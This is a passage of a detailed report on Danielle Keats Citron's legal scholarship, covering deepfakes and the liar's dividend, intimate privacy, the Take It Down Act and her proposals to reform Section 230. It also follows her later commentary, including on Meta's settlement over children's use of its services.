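Criminal prosecution can reach some anonymous deepfake makers, because the police have better means of tracing them than victims do. But Chesney and Citron expected only the most extreme cases to get police attention. Foreign intelligence officers would have little to fear from American prosecutors, so Chesney and Citron recommended economic sanctions against them. The president could impose these after declaring a national emergency over foreign attempts to spread falsehoods in American politics.

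Regulators had limited power over deepfakes. The Federal Trade Commission could act against them in deceptive advertising, and the Federal Election Commission might require campaigns to disclose them. The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees broadcasting, seemed to have no authority over social media.

Chesney and Citron's main legal proposal was that Section 230 should protect a platform only if it took "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses of its service, an idea Citron had earlier developed with Benjamin Wittes. A platform that failed this test could face lawsuits over its users' posts. Platforms would have to do more as detection technology improved.

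The obvious danger is that companies afraid of being sued would delete lawful posts. Chesney and Citron suggested capping damages, requiring victims to complain to the platform before suing, and discouraging frivolous lawsuits meant to silence people. They also suggested giving the law an expiry date, so that Congress could study what platforms had removed before deciding whether to renew it. These limits would help, but a small company still could not know in advance what a jury would find reasonable.

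Platforms can also change their own rules without waiting for Congress, and Chesney and Citron thought this might be the most important response. They asked companies to leave satire, art and educational uses alone, to tell users when they removed a suspected deepfake, and to give them a real chance to contest the decision. They called this technological due process, a standard Citron had first proposed for government agencies.

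Chesney and Citron worried about companies that would sell continuous recording of a customer's movements and surroundings. Politicians and celebrities might pay for this so that they could prove they had not done what a fake showed. Employers might then require it of their staff, and anyone who refused would seem to have something to hide. The company would also hold a huge amount of information about its customers and everyone they met.

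### Testimony, the TED talk and the liar's dividend

Citron took these warnings to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019. Fordham University (2019) reported that she told the committee fakes would soon be impossible to distinguish from real recordings and that one released during a close race could change the result. She was also urging presidential candidates to prepare for deepfakes before the 2020 election.

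In July she gave a TED talk in Edinburgh, and it had more than 800,000 views by the autumn. "We click, we share, we like, and we don't even think about it," she said. She called for a coordinated international response and better education for the police, journalists and the public.

That appeal to education is hard to reconcile with the best-known idea in her article with Chesney, the "liar's dividend". This is the advantage a liar gains when the public knows that recordings can be faked. Suppose a reporter publishes a genuine video of a mayor taking a bribe. If voters have heard many warnings about deepfakes, the mayor can more easily dismiss the video as a fake, and supporters who want to believe this have a respectable reason to do so. Chesney and Citron wrote that the dividend would grow as public education succeeded.

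They had no actual case to cite and based the prediction on how politicians already dismissed unwelcome reporting as "fake news". The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno later tested the prediction in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*, which appeared online in 2024. Participants learned of real political scandals and then read invented responses. In some of these, the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation.

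The false denial raised support for the politician when participants read about the scandal in text, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent, but it largely failed when they saw video of the scandal. This fits poorly with the original prediction, which was about recordings. It suggests that politicians can benefit from crying "fake", but by exploiting doubts about written news, which they can do without deepfakes.

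The finding on video may not last, because the experiments predate the cheap and convincing video generators of 2025 and 2026. People who have been fooled by several fakes may be more likely to doubt a real recording. Repeating the video experiments now would show whether Chesney and Citron's prediction was wrong or just premature.

### Sexual privacy as an interest of its own

Citron returned to fake sex videos in *Sexual Privacy*, which the Yale Law Journal published in May 2019. She grouped them with hidden cameras in bedrooms, photographs taken up women's skirts, nonconsensual intimate images and "sextortion", in which someone threatens to expose victims unless they supply sexual pictures or acts. Lawmakers had dealt with these one at a time, but Citron argued that they all invade the same interest and that the piecemeal approach had left odd gaps. For example, criminal law on sextortion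 depended on the victim's age, and neither criminal law nor privacy lawsuits were likely to cover photographs taken up a skirt.

She defined sexual privacy as the social norms that govern access to people's bodies and to information about their intimate lives. It covers the places where people undress or have sex, what they tell a partner about their fantasies or past, and their decisions about when to reveal their sexuality or gender. It also includes the limits on consent that she and Franks had defended in the case of Jane's photograph.

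Citron gave three reasons to treat sexual privacy as a distinct interest, as the law already does with health or financial privacy. People need control over their bodies and intimate information to work out who they are. They also need it to form close relationships, because partners confide in each other trusting that neither will share the secret. Women and minorities suffer most of the invasions, and can lose jobs and other opportunities as a result. The writer Janet Mock feared that if she told colleagues she was transgender, they would see little else about her.

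This account explains the wrong in a fake sex video better than the older privacy claims. The video may reveal nothing true about the woman in it, but it still takes away her choice about whether strangers see her as a sexual object. However, Citron uses the definition both for the norms people actually follow and for the norms they should follow. Existing norms have often denied women privacy, so most of her argument depends on the norms she thinks people should have. Readers who disagree about those will set the limits of sexual privacy differently.

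Some feminist scholars objected that privacy has long protected abusers. American courts once refused to punish husbands who beat their wives, on the grounds that the law should not intrude on the family. Citron replied that those courts had considered only the husband's privacy. She argued that a wife had no sexual privacy if her husband could inspect and hurt her body at will, and that a court that also considered her privacy would have had no reason to protect him.

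The reply works for wife-beating, where one person's claim to privacy is plainly a cover for violence. It would give less guidance when both people have a serious claim, such as when someone wants to describe a past relationship publicly and the former partner wants it kept secret. Citron asks whether privacy would support autonomy, intimacy and equality for everyone involved, and those values can conflict in such a case.

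Her proposed reforms followed from the broader concept. She wanted state and federal penalties for every kind of sexual privacy invasion, with heavier penalties when the motive was bias. She also wanted to deny certain platforms Section 230 immunity. She concentrated on abuse by individuals and left abuse by governments and companies for later work.

### Boston University and the MacArthur Fellowship

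Citron moved from Maryland to Boston University's law school in July 2019, after teaching as a visitor at Fordham the previous autumn. She told Boston University that she moved partly because she admired the dean, Angela Onwuachi-Willig, and the dean's work on critical race theory, which studies how law sustains racial inequality. She also cited the Cyber Alliance at the university's Hariri Institute, which brings together researchers in computer security, law and the social sciences.

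On 25 September 2019, the MacArthur Foundation named her one of that year's 26 fellows. The fellowship, often called the "genius" grant, paid her $625,000 over five years with no conditions on how she spent it. She said she would use at least part of the money to write her second book, on sexual privacy.

The MacArthur Foundation gave the award mainly for her work on online harassment. It credited her with documenting what victims suffer, treating the abuse as a civil rights problem and proposing remedies that respect the First Amendment. It described sexual privacy as a more recent extension of this work and did not mention deepfakes, although she had spent much of the summer speaking about them.

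### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed a federal law on sexual deepfakes six years after Citron's testimony. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, whether real or synthetic. The criminal ban took effect immediately, according to *Take It Down Act*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to give people a way to request the removal of such images. A platform has 48 hours from a valid request to take down the image and any identical copies it knows of, as the FTC (2026) explained when it began enforcing the duty. The law covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry users' posts, and those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images, according to the National Law Review.

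Chesney and Citron had wanted something broader, a flexible duty of reasonable care against many kinds of illegal use, but Congress set a fixed deadline for one kind of image. The two had also accepted that social networks with millions of posts a day could not plausibly answer every complaint within a day or two. Two days is more realistic when the complaints concern only intimate images, but a moderator may still have trouble telling whether the person in a picture agreed to its publication.

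Cole (2026) noted in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars for 15 Years* that free-speech advocates fear the deadline will lead to misuse and censorship. A company that risks a penalty for leaving a picture up has good reason to delete it without looking closely. When Congress passed the bill, CCRI, of which Citron had been vice-president, welcomed the new criminal offense but warned that the removal duty was open to misuse and could work against victims.

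The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received a 15-year sentence in September 2026. He had harassed women with threats and with real and AI-generated sexual images, and had posted fake sexual images of boys from his community. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, so the length of his sentence is a poor guide to what a court would impose for publishing a deepfake alone.

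Enforcement against companies has been milder. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, reminding them of the new duty. The FTC later sent letters warning 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, that they appeared to have no removal process. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, but the FTC said in the letters that it had not formally determined that anyone had broken the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was inviting victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act so far.

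Deepfake tools have spread, as Chesney and Citron predicted. In a letter to Meta dated 18 November 2026, published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), lawmakers cited research by AI Forensics that connected a network of 444 apps to more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January. Some of the apps showed their sexual deepfake features only to people who arrived through the advertisements. The removal duty does little about this trade because it applies only after someone has published an image and the victim has found it.

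## The University of Virginia since December 2020

Citron left Boston University for the University of Virginia after about a year and a half there. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation announced the move on 14 December 2020 in *Foundation funds pioneering law professor and preeminent public intellectual in the area* (2020). The foundation, a charity that supports scholarships and professorships at the university, pays for her chair and named it after Garrett Schenck, a law school alumnus and early donor. Her CV lists the job as starting in January 2021, probably because the new term began then.

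Citron had discussed a move to Virginia for years, but her family needed to live near a major airport, as Kelly (2023) reports in *What Do Cyber Civil Rights, a Tuxedo Cat and Skittles Have in Common?* The airport mattered less once the pandemic moved office work online. Citron was planning a sabbatical in Boston to write her second book when Virginia's law dean, Risa Goluboff, suggested she come early and write it as a Virginia professor. She accepted and cancelled planned visits to Harvard and the University of Chicago. She wrote the first draft while still in Boston, with help from Virginia's law librarians and student researchers.

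### The LawTech Center

The law school launched the LawTech Center in the autumn of 2021, with Citron as its first director. The American Law Institute's *The LawTech Center at UVA Law* (2021) reported the launch on 12 November. The school already had courses and several student groups on technology. Thirteen other professors joined the center as affiliates. Some study policy, such as the legal responsibilities of platforms or the use of algorithms in criminal sentencing. Others use computers to analyse large numbers of legal texts, or study how technology is changing lawyers' work.

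For one of its first projects, the center planned to investigate whether telling the public about attacks on critical infrastructure would help or do harm. According to UVA Law, private companies that ran water treatment plants and other utilities had no legal duty to disclose hacks. The center also planned to research what cities could do about privacy and to have students handle a simulated cyberattack. Since then it has hosted legal fellows and talks by authors. In 2024, for example, Citron interviewed the journalist Kashmir Hill about her book on a facial recognition company.

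Citron led the center alone until July 2023, when Elizabeth Rowe, a specialist in trade secrets, became co-director, according to UVA Law's *Elizabeth A. Rowe*. They probably still share the role, although Citron's current faculty profile calls her "director". UVA Law's *About the Program* called each of them "director" in 2024, and Stanford Law School's *Elizabeth Rowe*, a conference biography from 2026, still describes Rowe as co-director.

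### Intimate privacy as a civil right

In autumn 2022 Citron published *The Fight for Privacy*, the book she had come to Virginia to write. Its working title, *Intimate Privacy: A Civil Right*, describes its argument better. In it she discussed the companies and governments that "Sexual Privacy" had left aside, and changed her term to "intimate privacy", meaning control over access to one's body, health, sexuality and close relationships, and to the data about them.

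The individuals, as in her earlier work, are people who secretly film others, break into their phones or make deepfakes of them. Companies collect intimate data through products such as dating apps and period trackers, and thousands of websites earn advertising money from intimate images they invite users to post. Governments can gather such data themselves or get it from companies. This became more worrying in June 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, because a record of someone's periods could become evidence in a state that prosecutes abortion.

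American law mostly leaves commercial privacy to "notice and choice". A company describes its practices in a policy, and the law treats customers who use the product as having agreed. Citron thinks this is the wrong model for intimate data. She wants the law to treat intimate privacy as a civil right, which people do not give up by clicking a button, because they need it to work, speak and form relationships as equals. Companies holding intimate data would have to collect only what their service requires, protect it, and avoid using it against the people it describes.

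She also wants to let courts order platforms that enable intimate privacy violations to remove intimate images, real or fake, that they host without written permission. Damages are a poor remedy for someone who mainly wants the picture to disappear. Section 230 blocks these orders, so she would amend it to let victims sue for them.

A rule requiring written permission is easier for a moderator to apply than one that depends on what two former partners had understood. But without exceptions it is too broad. It would also cover a newspaper that published an explicit picture a politician had sent to a junior employee, even though the picture might be the best evidence of misconduct. American courts also distrust orders that suppress speech before a full trial, but victims need an order within days.

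The duties Citron would place on companies can conflict with the interests of shareholders, to whom directors answer. A period-tracking app that sells advertising, for example, makes money from the data she wants it to leave alone. A ban on collecting or selling certain data would be easier to enforce than a general duty to act in customers' interests, because a regulator could check compliance without judging the company's motives. The civil rights argument supports such bans most strongly where exposure causes people to lose jobs or keeps them from speaking, and less strongly where a company's use of intimate data is merely creepy.

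Any right of this kind also depends on courts being willing to hear the cases. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses. The Court held that the rest had suffered no "concrete" harm, so they could not sue in federal court over the false label in their files.

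Citron and Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, took up this problem in "Privacy Harms" (2022). They catalogued injuries that courts tend to overlook, such as anxiety, lost control over personal data and damage to relationships. They also argued that judges should require proof of harm when a lawsuit is meant to compensate someone, but not when it is meant to deter companies from breaking the law. The argument is sensible as policy, but the Supreme Court based its harm requirement on the Constitution, so Congress cannot remove it by statute. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so they have more room to adopt Citron and Solove's approach.

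### Rewriting Section 230

Citron first proposed changing Section 230 at a conference of privacy scholars in June 2008. She recalls in *How to Fix Section 230* (Citron, 2023) that an established scholar asked her afterwards whether she intended to "jail communists". She wanted platforms to owe victims a duty of care, but had not yet worked out the details.

Section 230 was a response to a 1995 ruling by a New York trial court against Prodigy, an early internet provider. Someone had accused a brokerage firm of fraud on a Prodigy message board. Because Prodigy used software to filter out profanity, the court held that it was a publisher, responsible for defamatory posts it had missed. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, feared that companies would stop moderating altogether, so they wrote Section 230 to protect a platform both when it removes too much and when it removes too little.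 Citron would keep the first protection, and all her proposals concern the second, which courts have extended even to sites that invite illegal posts.

*The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017) opens with Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random for private chats and warned on its front page that predators used it. Citron and Wittes proposed that a service should keep its Section 230 immunity only if it took reasonable steps against unlawful uses, a condition Citron later repeated with Chesney. They wanted Congress to write this into the statute, though they thought judges could also achieve much of it by reading the existing law more narrowly. In January 2022, a federal court in Florida ruled that Section 230 protected Omegle from a lawsuit over an alleged sex crime by one of its users against a child.

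Citron proposed a narrower condition to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 16 October 2019. In her *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Citron, 2019), she asked Congress to protect only platforms that moderate reasonably when faced with "clear illegality that causes demonstrable harm". This condition left out posts of doubtful legality and technical violations that hurt nobody.

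Her most striking example had little to do with speech. Radcliffe Haughton was under a restraining order that barred him from buying a gun. He used Armslist, a website for firearms sales, to find a seller who did not require a background check, and he killed his estranged wife and two of her co-workers with the gun he bought. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected the website.

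Citron also warned the committee against using a recent amendment as a model. Congress had removed the immunity of sites that knowingly host sex trafficking, and she argued that this recreated the Prodigy problem. When liability depends on what a company knows, the company can protect itself by deleting everything related to sex or by not looking at what it hosts. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids the second danger, since a company that refuses to look has plainly not taken them, but it does much less to prevent excessive deletion.

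By 2023 she had narrowed the duty again, to claims of intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and cyber harassment. A platform facing such a claim would be immune only if it proved that it had taken reasonable steps against this kind of abuse, though those steps need not have worked in the case before the court. Sites that deliberately solicit or encourage such material, or deliberately keep it online, would lose all immunity for it.

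She also wanted Congress to list the steps a company must take instead of leaving a jury to decide what was reasonable. The Regulatory Review's *Reconsidering Online Platforms’ Liability* (2024) gives two of them: running a system for reporting and reviewing abuse, and storing the data victims would need to identify their abusers and prove their case. This fills the largest gap in the 2017 proposal, which explained why reasonableness was the right standard but not what a company would have to do.

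A commentator on the legal news site Above the Law objects that the largest platforms already prohibit such abuse and fail to stop it because perfect moderation is impossible, not because Section 230 lets them ignore it. The 2023 version largely meets this objection by judging a platform on its system rather than on a single post it missed. The objection also doesn't apply to the sites that worry Citron most, whose operators don't want to moderate at all.

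The risk that platforms would remove too much is harder to answer. Under her proposal a platform could still delete a lawful post without fear of a lawsuit, because she keeps that part of the law, but it might have to defend leaving the post up, so deleting would often be cheaper. Her limit of three kinds of claim would reduce the number of posts under this pressure, but harassment is much harder to recognise than a naked picture, and an angry but lawful campaign against a public figure can look a lot like harassment.

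Citron's broader reply is that leaving abuse online also reduces speech, because victims close their accounts and stop writing. Citron and Penney (2024) criticise the assumption that content moderation has no benefits for free expression. They are right that it has some, but that doesn't settle how many lawful posts it would be worth losing to keep victims online. Answering that would require a record of what platforms deleted under such a law. Chesney and Citron's earlier suggestion of an expiry date and a review would have produced one.

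A written list of duties helps small sites because they can learn in advance what the law requires. But they would also have to prove in court that they complied, and much of the present law's value to them is that it can end a lawsuit early. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, stresses that many services depend on this protection and are often free to users. Exempting small sites would not solve the problem, since a site devoted to nonconsensual intimate images can be tiny. It would make more sense to scale the duties to a site's size, so that a hobby forum would need only a working address for complaints and someone to read them.

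The storage requirement is in tension with the rest of Citron's work on privacy, because records that let a victim identify a stalker would also let a company, a hacker or a government identify a whistle-blower. A short retention period, with disclosure only by court order, would reduce this risk, but a victim who discovered the abuse late might find the evidence gone.

### Public work since 2021

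According to her University of Virginia profile, Citron advised the Biden administration's White House Gender Policy Council, which coordinated federal policy on gender equality. In 2021, she also worked with House and Senate staff on amendments to Section 230.

Her recent work treats the next administration mainly as a threat. In a February 2025 talk at Virginia, reported in Virginia Law Weekly's *Law School Hosts LawTech Events*, she described how deepfake sex videos had become part of a routine for silencing critics. A journalist or researcher publishes something that embarrasses powerful people. They or their allies denounce the author, and an online mob responds with fake sex videos and rape threats and publishes the author's home address.

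One of her cases was Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had reported on human rights abuses implicating Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Another was Nina Jankowicz, whom the Biden administration chose in April 2022 to lead a new board on disinformation. Far-right outlets denounced Jankowicz within hours of the announcement. Citron (2023) had interviewed her for an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum. The essay again called for platforms to have a duty of care.

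The newest case was Katherine Long of the *Wall Street Journal*. She became a target after naming an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, who had posted racist comments. Around the same time, Elon Musk accused a *Wired* reporter of illegally exposing private information by naming six of his staff. No federal law bans that, but Citron said the Justice Department had hinted at investigations under the cyberstalking statute, which prosecutors seldom use for ordinary victims. She called accusing reporters of "online abuse" a new tool of digital authoritarianism.

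This is an uncomfortable development for someone who has spent years asking prosecutors to take that statute seriously. Officials can present a news story they dislike as harassment, and a broader law makes this easier, which is a good reason to prefer narrow offences. A prosecutor would struggle to use a ban on nonconsensual intimate images against a reporter who had published six names.

Citron was also pessimistic about the alternatives to prosecution. Police do not know where to begin with thousands of anonymous attackers, and Section 230 prevents victims from suing the platforms, the one party with money. Companies had built up their safety teams in the 2010s after advertisers revolted, but she said this effort peaked in 2020. Since then, companies had cut the teams, and advertisers had not objected as strongly as before.

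Citron has continued to criticize companies that profit from intimate data. The profile *Danielle Keats Citron*, from the university's technology and democracy lab (DTD Lab), features a Project Syndicate article on how online wellness businesses use such data to sell menopausal women unnecessary or potentially harmful hormones and supplements.

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, misled the public about safety and improperly collected children's data. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the agreement still needed court approval. The settlement would limit young users to two hours a day on the two services combined, restrict use at night and require stronger age checks. About $5.3 billion depended on YouTube and TikTok adopting certain protections and making matching payments.

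Citron told UVA Today's *Q&A* (2026) that the sum would not hurt Meta, and in a Bloomberg interview she called it a "pittance" beside the company's profits. Meta held about $90 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. The part of the settlement that did not depend on Meta's competitors was about $11.7 billion, or roughly 13% of that. This is large for a legal settlement, but Meta could pay it without borrowing.

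Her objections to the terms are more important. Parents can override most of the limits, and she expects many to give in because they are tired, busy and fond of their children. This is a reasonable guess based on her own experience and conversations with other parents. The limits could still do some good if most families leave the settings alone. She also pointed out that Meta had not promised to stop collecting and sharing data about teenagers. The federal children's privacy law that the states had relied on covers only those under 13, so the settlement left older teenagers without protection from this collection and sharing, which parental controls would not stop.

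Citron said the states' case concerned Meta's own data collection and the design of its services, which she compared to the way casinos exploit slot machine players. Claims of this kind largely avoid Section 230 because they do not blame the company for what its users posted. For the same reason, they are much less help to a woman whose former partner has posted her picture.

### Rankings and honours

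Citron joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2023 and won a leadership award from the IAPP in 2024, according to her own list of *Honors & Awards*. She also advises the American Law Institute on its restatement of defamation and privacy law. Restatements have no legal force, but judges often consult them, so her advice may influence courts that have never considered her articles.

The University of Virginia often mentions that Citron was the top legal scholar of 2024 and 2025. She was the first woman to top this ranking, which comes from two law librarians at George Mason University. Its third edition, *The Top 100 Legal Scholars of 2025* (Willey and Knapp, 2026), counts how often other law journal articles have cited the work each scholar published from 2019 to 2021. Citron's articles from those years had 670 citations, according to the ABA Journal's *Women top list of most-cited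 law faculty, new study finds*. The 2024 edition used articles from 2018 to 2020, according to UCLA Law's *Five professors are recognized for their excellence in legal scholarship*.

Because of the window, both rankings mostly reflect work she published before moving to Virginia. "Sexual Privacy" and the deepfakes article with Chesney came out in 2019, while "Privacy Harms" and "How to Fix Section 230" are too recent to count. Citations also measure attention rather than agreement, since critics have to cite the articles they dispute.

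A ranking on Leiter Reports (2024), a blog by the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, used a different method and gave a similar result within her field. Citron had about 1,330 citations from 2019 to 2023, the most of any scholar of law and technology. Solove, her co-author on "Privacy Harms", came second with about 1,070.
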